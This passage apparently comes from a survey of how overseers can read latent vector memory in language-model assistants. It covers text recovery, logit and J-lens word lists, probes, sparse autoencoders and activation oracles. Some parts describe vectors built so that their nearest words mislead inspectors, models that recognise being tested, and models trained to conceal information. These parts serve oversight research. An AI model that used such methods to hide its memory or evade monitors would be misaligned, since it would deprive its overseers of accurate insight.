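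AutoCompressor's results give a sense of how much information is lost. They use perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. A model based on Llama-2 scored 5.40 with no earlier text, 5.07 with 150 summary vectors standing for 6,144 tokens, and 4.76 when a comparable model read all 6,144 tokens. The vectors gave about half the benefit of the full text. The latest 512 tokens in plain text did just as well, at 5.06.

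Memory stored as vectors seems to lose names most. On NarrativeQA, Fallahpour and colleagues compared Memorilla with a search that pastes the 50 most similar passages into the prompt. Memorilla scored 4.9 points higher on questions beginning with "why" and 7.0 higher on those beginning with "how", but 3.5 points lower on "who" and 2.9 lower on "which". By analogy, an assistant with this kind of memory might know why releases don't go out on Fridays but forget that it was Dana who asked. On FactKG, 15.9% of questions were answered correctly only by Memorilla and 10.0% only by the search, so a system using both could beat either.

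The largest reported advantages of vectors over text shrink when text memory gets similar training. On LoCoMo, a test about long conversations, *ElasticMem* answered 84% of questions correctly, while the best existing text systems in its comparison answered about 42%. A model that reads its memories as text reached 68% when trained with the same kind of reward. In ALFWorld, the trained text version reached 44.9% and ElasticMem 52.9%. Vectors were still ahead, but the two set-ups differ in other ways too, and the paper gives no margins of error. Other vector systems did worse than text. With the larger of the two models tested, a text system called Mem0 succeeded in 42% of ALFWorld episodes, while three other vector systems, including MemGen and AutoCompressor, succeeded in between 22% and 36%.

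### Design choices that affect legibility

None of these systems stores its memory in words a person could read, but some leave an overseer much more to work with.

Vector memory is much easier to correct if the original text still exists and each item has its own vectors. *ElasticMem* keeps the text as part of its store. Memorilla doesn't need the text to answer, but a developer could keep it. If Dana now prefers the phone, someone can correct her note and encode it again without touching anyone else's. A block of vectors that blends every turn together has no separate entry to replace. But the original text doesn't show what survived compression. Dana's manager could read about the penicillin allergy in the source and wrongly assume that the assistant's memory still includes it.

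The vectors may also change with the question. An ICAE memory is the same whatever the user asks, so an overseer could examine it once. Memorilla makes a new set for every question, and a set made for "Schedule the release" might contain the Friday rule while one made for "Order lunch" does not. An overseer who examines one set learns little about the next, so an audit would have to save the vectors from each use. *ElasticMem* falls in between. The question determines which items it uses and how many vectors each one gets, but after training, an item's converted vectors are always the same.

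Training determines whether there is any text that the vectors should correspond to. ICAE is trained to reproduce its source, so the unchanged model can write the text back out from the vectors. It did so almost perfectly for texts of up to 300 tokens, but its accuracy began to fall beyond 400 tokens. Its mistakes could be fluent. For example, it restored "behaves similarly to explicit finetuning", which described a certain kind of learning, as "behaves like us to the same extent". These tests came before the second round of training, on questions, which could change what the vectors hold.

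Training that rewards only success does not require the vectors to preserve any text. The eight TextWorld vectors might encode a map, a warning about a locked door, or a push towards unexplored rooms, and any of these could raise the score. Even with a record of every turn of the game, a person would have no reference text for checking a translation of the vectors.

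## Can the original text be recovered from the vectors?

The most direct way to read latent memory would be to turn the vectors back into the text they came from. If a tool could do this reliably for the four vectors that hold Dana's note, her manager could read the note as easily as a text file. Researchers have recovered text from several kinds of vector, sometimes word for word. How well this works depends mostly on what the developers trained the vectors to do.

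### How much text fits in one vector

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and picking out one of them takes log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits. If the model could use every bit, one vector could therefore specify at most

65,536 ÷ 16.97 ≈ 3,860 tokens

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how close real models come to this ceiling. For each of 50 book passages at several lengths, they placed one vector in front of the text, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted the vector up to 5,000 times to make the text more probable. The longest passages that Llama-3.1-8B could predict with over 99% accuracy had 1,568 tokens, about 41% of the ceiling.

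The model would have predicted some of those tokens without the vector. Subtracting them leaves about 1,094 tokens that the vector contributed, or 28% of the ceiling. Fan fiction published after the model's release gave almost the same results, so the model wasn't just reproducing books from its training data. With random words, which the model can hardly predict, the longest sequence was 792 tokens. The limit seems to depend on how unpredictable the text is, not on its length. By the researchers' measure, the vector removed 4,866 bits of the model's uncertainty about the books and 4,541 bits of its uncertainty about the random words.

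Capacity also grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. Dana's note has about 20 tokens, so four vectors could hold it along with many pages of other material. An overseer therefore can't conclude that a memory contains little because it has few vectors. Practical encoders, which compress a text in one go instead of fitting a vector to it, hold far less. Kuratov and colleagues put the limit for such encoders at about ten tokens per vector for lossless compression.

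However, the test behind the 99% threshold used teacher forcing, which means the model received the correct earlier tokens at each step. Someone who has only the vector can't supply those tokens, so the model has to continue from its own output, and one early mistake can make the rest of the text wrong. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two procedures on 1,568-token texts. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.96% of tokens right with teacher forcing but only 40% without it, with huge variation between texts.

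They then fitted vectors by adding one token at a time, stopping when the model could no longer reproduce the whole text perfectly. These vectors held 1,438 tokens on average, which the model reproduced without errors in free writing. One vector can therefore hold several pages, but high accuracy under teacher forcing doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the text.

### Fitting a vector to one text

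In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) used the same basic method on shorter texts and stopped adjusting each vector once the model reproduced the text exactly. For each kind of text, the table shows how many out of 20 each model reproduced exactly from a single vector.

| Model | Blog, 100 characters | Blog, 1,000 characters | Spanish university web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
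| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The longer texts averaged a little over 200 tokens. With the largest model, fitting a vector took about 18 seconds for a short blog text and two minutes for a long one.

If an assistant stored Dana's note like this, anyone with the vector and the model could recover the note. But the method needs the text to make the vector, so it can't decipher a memory that another system produced. It also doesn't yet give the assistant a useful memory, because Sastre and Rosá couldn't get the unchanged model to do anything with the stored information except repeat it.

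Fitted vectors are also hard to compare. When Kuratov and colleagues fitted several vectors to the same 64-token text from different random starting points, the results were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Vectors partway between two good ones produced errors in every case they examined. So an overseer couldn't measure the distance between two such memories to check whether they hold the same note, or expect a small adjustment to a vector to make a small change to the text.

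### Training an encoder and a decoder

A practical memory needs an encoder that can compress new text quickly, and reading it requires a decoder that can restore the text. *NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the two to work together. Both are copies of the Qwen3-8B model with different small add-ons. The encoder reads a text followed by a special marker, and the encoder's final activation becomes the first memory vector. The system adds this vector to the input and runs the encoder again to get the second, and so on for up to 15 vectors. Because the system stores these activations, the results concern latent memory itself.

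Training has two stages. In the first, the model receives a text, the marker and the same text again, and learns to produce the second copy. This teaches it to write out whatever comes before the marker. The resulting model is the decoder.

The second stage trains only the encoder, which starts as a copy of the decoder. At first, one vector replaces the first 16 tokens of the text, while the rest remain as words. The decoder tries to restore the missing tokens, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce the decoder's errors. Then two vectors replace 32 tokens, and so on until 15 vectors replace 240 tokens. When the researchers skipped the gradual steps, a score for word overlap with the original fell from 85.5 to 73.9 out of 100 on passages from English exams.

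The full system scored between 85.5 and 98.2 on the five collections of text in the main test. On LoCoMo, whose long conversations are closest to an assistant's real use, it scored 96.1. ICAE, the earlier autoencoder, scored between 60.8 and 78.9 with 128 vectors. The test used a published version of ICAE that was built on a different model and had already been trained for later tasks, which may have made it worse at restoring text.

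NextMem's vectors also tolerate some damage. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 changed the overlap scores by less than one point. Zhang and colleagues then tested random noise. With a little noise, the decoder restored a short biography of someone called Alice almost perfectly. With twice as much, the text still read well but said she lived in San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. With three times as much, the text became repetitive and broke off in the middle of a sentence. An overseer would notice the broken text but couldn't tell from the text alone that the city was wrong.

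Overlap scores hardly register such errors, just as A-MAC's word-matching check on written notes can miss an added "not".

Another test suggests that a developer might be able to correct one part of a memory like this, such as Dana's preference for email, without replacing the rest. In a paragraph of eight sentences, the researchers changed the names and objects one sentence at a time and measured how far each vector moved. Changes to early sentences mostly moved the early vectors, and changes to later sentences mostly moved the later ones. But the researchers did not test whether anyone can edit the vectors directly without side effects.

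### Inverting search embeddings

A separate model can learn to recover text from the vectors used in search systems, even though those vectors are made only to find similar texts and nobody trains them to give the text back. As Sastre and Rosá describe it, Li, Xu and Song (2023) took vectors from existing sentence-embedding models, gave each one to a language model as its first input, and fine-tuned that model to write the original sentence. Anyone who can run the embedding model can produce the training examples by embedding sentences they already have.

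Kugler and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder in a similar way on the contextual embeddings of BERT, an older language model. These embeddings are activations, and BERT computes one for every token, so the decoder didn't have to undo the compression of a whole note into one vector.

Inversion matters even when memory is stored as text. If someone deletes Dana's note but leaves its search vector in the database, an outsider who obtains the vector might recover her allergy from it. Memorilla's stored document vectors are the same kind of vector, so inversion would be a natural way to try to read them. But each one represents a whole document, and success with single sentences doesn't show that inversion would work on longer text.

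The distinction between search vectors and memory is also becoming less clear, because memory vectors can be used for search. Zhang and colleagues averaged NextMem's vectors and used the result as a search key. On LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory for assistants, a relevant passage was among the top five results for 82% of questions, compared with 90% for a dedicated search model. A developer who accepts the lower accuracy can use the same vectors to find notes and restore their text. Anyone who steals the vectors can do the same.

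### What never reached the vectors

A decoder can only recover what the encoder kept. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat all memory compression, from written summaries to vectors, as a trade-off between size and error. This is the subject of rate-distortion theory, which asks how little error is possible at a given size. For a memory of B bits that is too small for the question, they derive a minimum:

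chance of a wrong answer ≥ (uncertainty about the answer − B − 1) ÷ log₂(number of possible answers)

Suppose someone asks the assistant for ten yes-or-no medical facts about Dana, and every combination of answers is equally likely. There are 1,024 combinations, so the uncertainty is 10 bits. If the memory holds only 4 bits, the probability that the assistant gets at least one fact wrong is at least (10 − 4 − 1) ÷ 10 = 50%. The actual probability would be much higher, since a guess at the other six facts is right only once in 64 tries.

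A vector of 65,536 bits has room for ten facts, but an encoder may retain very little about subjects that its training seldom rewarded. The inequality also holds if B is the relevant information that the vectors actually retain. A better decoder can't recover what is missing, because nothing it computes from the vectors can add information about Dana that they lack.

The timing of the compression also matters. A system that compresses before anyone has asked a question has to divide the available space among all the questions that might come. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that this uses up as many bits as it would take to specify the question. A system like Memorilla, which makes its vectors after seeing the question, can therefore answer more accurately at the same size.

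This advantage is a drawback for an overseer, because if the question has nothing to do with Dana's health, even a perfect decoder may return text that omits the allergy, although the stored document still contains it.

Vectors trained only for success at a task, like those of the TextWorld agent, are even harder to decode. Training a decoder requires examples that pair vectors with the right text, and there may be no right text for these vectors. Pairing them with transcripts of the games would at best teach the decoder to restore parts of a transcript, not to describe how the vectors affect the agent's actions. This conclusion is based on how developers make the vectors, not on an experiment.

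Loss is also harder to see in vectors than in text. A person reading a written summary can see that it doesn't mention an allergy, but can't see such a gap in a table of numbers. Colaco and Lahjouji point out that a single opaque vector can silently drop information needed to answer a later question. They cite a study of gist tokens, the compressed instructions described earlier, in which compression barely reduced performance on questions about long documents but failed systematically on tests of exact recall. The study's name for one of these failures is "lost if surprise". If unexpected details are the first to go, that is a problem for overseers, who often care most about those details.

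Repeated compression can make the loss worse. Colaco and Lahjouji tested this with text memory, using a small model that read a long document in parts and kept replacing its notes with a new summary. After the last part, it recalled between 33% and 56% of twelve facts, and it did worst when it summarised most often. A version that kept the original parts and searched them recalled about 95%. A system that repeatedly compresses its own vectors could lose facts in the same way, and nobody could detect this by reading the intermediate versions.

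### Information the model can't use

Even if a decoder restores Dana's note perfectly, the assistant may not be able to extract the allergy from the vectors itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having a model answer questions directly from the vectors and then from the text that the decoder had restored. The figures are the percentages of answers that a language model judged correct. The last column is for answers from the original text.

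| Questions from | NextMem: vectors | NextMem: decoded text | ICAE: vectors | ICAE: decoded text | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.8 | 80.7 | 85.7 | 82.3 | 93.5 |
| SQuAD | 32.2 | 75.7 | 77.8 | 70.7 | 93.4 |
| LoCoMo | 28.7 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 69.9 |
| LongMemEval | 19.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 69.7 |

On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the text decoded from NextMem's vectors contained enough to answer 76% of the questions, but the model could answer only 32% directly from the vectors. An overseer who read the decoded text would therefore greatly overestimate what the model could do with its memory, unless the model also decoded the vectors before using them. Decoding them first would help oversight because the model and the overseer would read the same words, but it would lose much of the saving from using vectors because the model would again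 have to process the full text.

With ICAE, by contrast, the model answered somewhat better from the vectors than from the decoded text on three of the four sets of questions, so the vectors gave it information missing from that text. In this case, an overseer relying on the decoded text could underestimate how much information the assistant has.

Vectors fitted to one text can harm a model's performance on other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues gave a model such a vector followed by the passage it encoded. The model's performance fell moderately on multiple-choice questions and collapsed almost completely when it had to write its answers. Blocking the vector's influence in the early layers restored the model's abilities. The researchers suggest that the vector steers the model towards one exact output rather than giving it content it can use flexibly. That explanation doesn't fit ICAE, whose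 vectors the model can use to answer questions, but the experiment does show that perfect recovery alone is weak evidence that a model can use a vector's content for other tasks.

Someone can check whether the assistant uses the allergy by adapting the deletion test for written notes. They would encode Dana's note with and without the allergy, then compare what the assistant does. If it does the same thing both times, either the encoder lost the allergy or the assistant ignores it, and decoding the vectors could help show which.

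### When the decoder guesses

A decoder is itself a language model, and it can produce a plausible sentence even when the vectors contain little information. Zhang and colleagues published an example very similar to Dana's case, in which they gave NextMem a 263-word description of Alice, well beyond the length it was designed for. The original ended by saying that she was severely allergic to roasted peanuts and always checked ingredients, but the decoded version ended with "She has no dietary restrictions."

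The decoder produced a complete sentence on the right subject with the opposite meaning. If the output had stopped before the allergy, a careful reader might have looked for the missing part. The decoded text doesn't show whether the encoder dropped the allergy or the decoder misread vectors that still contained it. In the second case, an assistant using the vectors directly might still avoid peanuts.

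Dana's note is much shorter, so it could probably be recovered far more accurately. But Zhang and colleagues saw slightly lower scores on short texts, possibly because the decoder added things that weren't in the original. If the same sentence came at the end of a long file about Dana, her manager could be in the same position as a reader of Alice's description.

A decoder can also guess a word correctly when the vectors don't hold it. Penicillin is a well-known drug allergy, so a decoder might write "penicillin" even if the vectors show only that the note mentions a drug allergy. If it would do so one time in four without the memory, a correct answer needs only log₂ 4 = 2 bits from the vectors. For a drug it would name one time in a thousand, a correct answer needs about 10 bits and is much better evidence that the vectors hold the name. This is why Kuratov and colleagues subtracted the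 tokens that the model could predict by itself.

An overseer can check for guessing in a similar way, by changing "penicillin" in the note to a rarely mentioned drug, then encoding and decoding the new note. If the decoder still writes "penicillin", it was guessing. If it writes the new drug, the encoder and decoder can carry that kind of detail, at least in a note of that length. But the check needs a text the overseer already knows. For an old memory whose source is gone, it can show how far to trust the decoder in general, but not whether this particular "penicillin" came from Dana.

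## What do word lists, probes and features show?

Some tools give short labels for a vector rather than restoring the text of the memory. The labels can be words the vector resembles, words it makes the model more likely to write, or the answer to one question chosen in advance. These tools can label a vector even when its source text is gone, but researchers have mostly tested them on activations, not stored memory.

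### The nearest words

A memory vector enters the model where a word's embedding would go, so the obvious way to read it is to look for the embeddings it most resembles. A common measure is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The label is the word with the highest score:

label of z = the word x for which z · E(x) is largest

Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 4,096, and one of Dana's memory vectors were (2, 1, −1). With invented embeddings for four words, the scores would be:

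| Word | Its embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| email | (1, 1, 0) | 2 + 1 + 0 | 3 |
| allergic | (1, −1, −1) | 2 − 1 + 1 | 2 |
| phone | (1, 0, 1) | 2 + 0 − 1 | 1 |
| Friday | (−1, 1, 1) | −2 + 1 − 1 | −2 |

The label is "email". The second-ranked word is "allergic", so the vector may also hold something about the allergy, but someone who sees only the top word would miss it. They also couldn't tell from the label whether Dana prefers email or has asked never to receive any.

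Very different vectors can also share a label. The vector (4, 3, 2) scores 7 for "email", 6 for "phone", 1 for "Friday" and −1 for "allergic". Its label is still "email", although "allergic" has dropped from second place to last. Each word is the label for a region of vectors, but the model computes with the exact vector.

### Vectors with misleading neighbours

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested how much a vector's nearest words can differ from what the vector makes a model do. Without changing the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they trained a few input vectors to make it perform a task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. These vectors encode a task rather than a memory, but they enter the model in the same place as memory vectors.

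The researchers then added a second goal to the training, which pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of an unrelated text:

loss = errors on the task + γ × distance from the embeddings of the unrelated text

They repeated this with γ at 0.01 for 62 texts, including 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. The last column below shows how closely the vectors' nearest words matched the unrelated text, where 100 is a perfect match.

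| Task | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, pulled towards unrelated text | Match with unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Opinion or fact | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One set of vectors sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, but its nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another set graded film reviews, but its nearest words formed a line of computer code. When the researchers pulled the vectors towards a correct description of the task, accuracy fell about as much as when they pulled them towards unrelated text.

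Khashabi and colleagues attribute this to the infinitely many vectors around each word and to the model's many layers, which can turn small differences in the input into large differences in the output. The effect was stronger in larger models. The pull towards unrelated text reduced accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and by only 0.2% in the largest. With four vectors, however, the nearest words matched the chosen text poorly, scoring under 60. Dana's note also has four vectors, but today's models are far larger than GPT-2, so it is hard to know whether four would still be too few.

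The researchers produced these mismatches on purpose, so the numbers don't measure how often nearest words mislead in ordinary use. With ordinary training, the nearest words mostly looked irrelevant to the task. Deliberate mismatches matter if a developer has something to hide. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company selling vectors that rank job applicants and discriminate against a minority. The company reassures its customers by pointing to the vectors' harmless nearest words.

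### Words the model is inclined to say

For activations, there is a better comparison than the embedding table. At the end of its computation, a model multiplies the last activation by a matrix W_U, which has one row per token, to get a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this last step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words. The method relies on earlier layers using the same coordinates as the last one, which is roughly true near the end of the model but not near the beginning.

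Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change to each number in an activation would change each number in the last layer, at the same position t and at later positions t′. They then averaged the results over positions and 1,000 texts:

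J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The averaging is meant to capture which words an activation makes the model more likely to output across contexts. If J_ℓ left the activation unchanged, the formula would be the same as the logit lens.

In one test, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens listed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The model wrote none of these words. On a question that required the model to think of Mars before answering "red", the J-lens also listed "color" in layers where the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah".

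The J-lens gives mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and memory vectors enter before the first layer, so reading them this way would take extra care. Because of this noise, *U-Space* (2026) reads activations two-thirds of the way through the model. It also describes a variant, the R-lens, that reads earlier layers more cleanly. An overseer could let the model process the memory through the early layers and then read the activations at the memory's positions. If the memory comes first in the input, these activations depend only on the memory, because no position attends to later ones. But the J-lens is an average over ordinary text, and memory vectors may lie far from any word's vector, so the overseer would first have to test it on memories whose content they know.

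The lists are also limited to single tokens, so a concept that needs several can show up in pieces. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of a model that has to think of a black hole to answer a question, while the J-lens shows only "black". Their method has the model complete such fragments into candidate phrases, using the prompt as context, and scores each phrase against the activation. Over 2,400 test sentences and five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the figure rose to between 80% and 99%, so most failures came from never proposing that phrase. Proposing it would probably be harder still for a memory with no surviving text, because there would be no source prompt to use as context.

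Even a list with all the right words doesn't show how they relate to each other. "Dana", "Friday" and "deploy" could come from a ban on deploying on Fridays or from a request to deploy on Friday.

### Probes and the questions behind them

A probe gives a narrower answer than a word list, but it can test for something that no single word expresses. To build one for drug allergies, a researcher collects vectors from many notes, labels each note by whether it mentions a drug allergy, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

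probability of an allergy = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes out high for the first group and low for the second. The probe is called linear because it only takes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers before converting it into a probability. Once trained, it costs almost nothing to run, so a company could check every stored memory with it.

This probe might detect Dana's allergy, but it would never detect the Friday rule, because nobody trained it on examples of release rules. If the company also built a probe for passwords, Dana's memory could pass both checks and still contain her political views. The company could add a probe for politics, but only after someone thought that the assistant might store political views.

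A positive result can mislead too. If most of the allergy notes in the training set came from medical conversations, the probe may have learned to detect medical talk in general. Testing the probe on medical notes that don't mention allergies would show whether this happened. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that a probe can find information that a vector contains but the model never uses.

The TextWorld agent's vectors have no matching text, so it is hard to know what to test for. A probe might learn to predict whether the nearest door was locked, but if the vectors mainly encode something else, the researcher would have to guess what that is before building a probe for it.

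Word lists partly avoid this problem because they rank the entire vocabulary, but the problem returns when someone uses them to monitor a model automatically. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the J-lens when a model recognised that it was being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens scores at the start of a model's answer to predict whether the model would produce a certain marker. It measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the marker scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance. Anthropic's method of reading the list gave a median AUC of 0.53 across four benchmarks, and a method with a larger set of words gave 0.72. Both methods used the same activations, so the improvement came from how the researchers chose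 and scored the words.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

Sparse autoencoders let the concepts come from the data. A small network learns to rebuild each activation from a large collection of directions d, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The f's are zero or positive, and the network computes them from h. Its training loss is

loss = squared error in rebuilding h + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

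The second term keeps most of the f's at zero. Each direction is called a feature, and there are usually many more features than numbers in the vector. Some features respond to a recognisable idea, such as a person's name.

The features come without labels, so a sparse autoencoder can pick up a concept that nobody expected, but someone still has to recognise it. Researchers usually look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and decide what those texts have in common, or have a language model do this. If a memory has no source text, researchers could only look at the situations in which the system produced or used it.

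Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested whether a model depends on the features that look most meaningful. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other, so the right answer is the name that appears only once. Some of the sparse autoencoder's features responded strongly to particular names. Removing one of these features lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7. With fifteen name features removed at once, the model still got 98% of the test sentences right.

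Those fifteen features accounted for 31% of the variation in the activations, while the whole autoencoder accounted for 99.7%. The features that responded most exclusively to one name tended to have less effect on the answer. This is one independent researcher's study of a very small model on a single task, but it shows how an overseer could delete a feature convincingly labelled as Dana's name and still leave the assistant able to identify her from the rest of the vector.

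### Changing the vector to test the label

Labels show what a vector resembles or contains. To test whether the model uses it, somebody has to change the vector, as in the deletion test for written notes. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens before the model answered. They then exchanged the activation's "Soccer" part for a "Rugby" part, and the model answered "Rugby". For an activation h, the exchange is

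new h = h + V(c′ − c)

The two columns of V are the J-lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby". The two numbers in c measure how much of each direction is in the activation h, and c′ has these numbers swapped. The part of h at right angles to both directions stays the same.

This is closer to replacing one word in a note than anything a word list can do alone. In Dana's memory, an overseer could try replacing "email" with "phone", then check that the assistant calls her and still knows about penicillin. The experiments changed activations while the model was running, so a lasting edit to a stored memory vector would need a separate test.

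Researchers also used interventions to test how much a word list leaves out. They split vectors for whole concepts into a part made up of a few J-lens directions, which people can read as words, and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation, but it had a much larger effect than the remainder when the model had to name what it was thinking of. Swapping the J-lens part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

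The remainder still matters for other tasks. In text with lines of fixed width, the length of a line affected where the model broke it, even when no word for that length appeared in the J-lens. So the assistant may still act on the penicillin allergy when "penicillin" is missing from a word list.

Removing part of a vector and seeing no change is also hard to interpret. Removing the fifteen name features made little difference, perhaps because the model could get the names from elsewhere in the activation. Seeing a change can mislead too, because damaging any part of a vector may make the model perform worse. An overseer can be more confident in a label if the intervention produces the specific change the label predicts and a random change of the same size doesn't.

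### Memory with no source text

Some memory vectors were never made from a text. *MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) describes an agent built on a language model with fixed weights and two small trained add-ons. As the model writes, an add-on called the trigger uses the model's activations at punctuation marks to determine whether to call for memory. If it does, the other add-on, the weaver, turns the activations so far into a short sequence of memory vectors, usually two, four or eight. The model then continues writing with these vectors as extra input.

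The weaver learns from past tasks, either by imitating successful attempts or from rewards. The agent's experience is therefore stored in the weaver's weights (parametric memory), but the model receives it as memory vectors made for that moment. With Qwen3-8B, success in the ALFWorld household tasks rose from 58.9% to 90.6%, while training the model's own weights with the same reward method reached 85.6%. MemGen did far worse on these tasks in the *ElasticMem* comparison, so its advantage may depend heavily on the set-up.

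To see what the vectors contained, Zhang and colleagues converted each one to a vocabulary token. The result was "UPPORT...',eniable certif" before the agent began to reason about which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States in December 1993. The same string appeared before a question about who sang a hit from the 1970s. On maths problems, many strings repeated the word "even", whatever the problem was about. The researchers call the memories unreadable to humans.

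The repeated strings could mean that these vectors mark a stage of the task, such as the start of reasoning, and contain nothing about the particular question. But very different vectors can have the same nearest words, so the two memories might also differ in ways the strings don't show. Comparing the vectors directly would help decide between these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns in the vectors by averaging those in each memory and sorting the averages into clusters. Memories from similar tasks, such as two sets of coding problems, lay close together. The researchers then ran the agent on trivia questions while discarding the memories near one cluster at a time, and human annotators sorted the agent's failures into eight types.

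When the researchers discarded the memories near one cluster, the agent made more errors in planning and in combining information, so they called this cluster "planning memory". Discarding the memories near another cluster led to more mistakes with tools and answer formats, so they called it "procedural memory". They called two more clusters "working memory" because, without them, the agent more often misunderstood the task or acted against its own reasoning. They conclude that the system developed a human-like memory hierarchy without anyone designing it.

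The evidence supports a weaker claim, that at least some of the memories affected the agent's behaviour in ways readers could not have guessed from the unreadable strings, because discarding memories changed how the agent failed. But the paper describes no comparison in which the researchers discarded the same number of memories at random, so some of the extra errors could come from having fewer memories of any kind. The clusters also overlap in function, since removing one of the "working memory" clusters harmed planning too. The method for discarding memories was loose as well. The researchers averaged each memory's vectors, found the ten nearest vectors among the vocabulary's embeddings and all the cluster centres, and discarded the whole memory if the chosen cluster's centre was one of the ten. A single memory could therefore count as belonging to more than one cluster. The paper also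 sets the number of clusters at four but refers to five.

Even if a better-controlled experiment confirmed the names, they would describe only what each group of memories is for, not what any one memory contains. For example, an overseer could learn that a vector helps the agent plan without learning what the agent plans to do.

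## Can another model translate the vectors into sentences?

Unlike a word list, a sentence can show how "Friday" and "deploy" relate in Dana's memory. Several groups have therefore built activation verbalizers, language models that take another model's vectors as input and describe them in English. All the experiments in this section used activations, not stored memory.

### From prompting to training

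The earliest verbalizers needed no training. SelfIE (Chen and colleagues, 2024) and Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) insert an activation into a prompt, either in place of a word's embedding or at a later layer, and have the model write about it. Models can do this to some extent, although in ordinary use they never receive a middle-layer activation in place of a word.

LatentQA (Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds training. Researchers give an assistant an instruction, such as "Talk like a pirate", and record its activations during a conversation. They insert the activations into a second model's prompt, along with a question like "What is the assistant's tone?", and train the second model to answer correctly. They know the correct answer because they wrote the instruction, so the method depends on examples where somebody already knows what the activations should contain.

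### Putting questions to an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to more kinds of question. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. To ask about three activations from layer 18, a researcher writes a prompt like this:

> Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The question marks are placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, software adds one recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

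new h = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, so the formula gives every inserted vector the same length as the activation already there. The rest of the oracle then processes the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

The oracle trained on about a million examples, including the LatentQA questions and seven sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. It also had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the passage the activations came from. This task needs no labels, so researchers can make examples from any text.

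The hardest tests used models trained to conceal information. One group of models had learned to help a user guess a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Another model followed hidden instructions that it had to decode from its prompt. The oracle identified these instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. On two of the three concealment tests, oracles also did at least as well as the best methods that only prompt the model and read its replies.

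Karvonen and colleagues describe and try to answer an objection to verbalizers from Li and colleagues (2025). A verbalizer might just recover the text the model was reading and answer from that, without finding anything else in the activations. To test this, one can teach a model invented biographies, show it only a person's name, and ask the verbalizer for the person's favourite food, which the text doesn't mention. Li and colleagues found that LatentQA models did hardly better than chance.

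Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 invented people. An untrained model answered about 5% of the open-ended questions correctly. Fully trained oracles answered about 14% correctly on the open models and 35% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. So oracles can find a little information that isn't in the text. The information may be hard to find by any method, since probes scored only 25% on a related set of questions.

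When a memory was made from text, recovering that text would be a success, because Dana's manager wants to know what the note said. The objection matters more for memories like the TextWorld agent's, whose vectors may encode something that isn't in any text.

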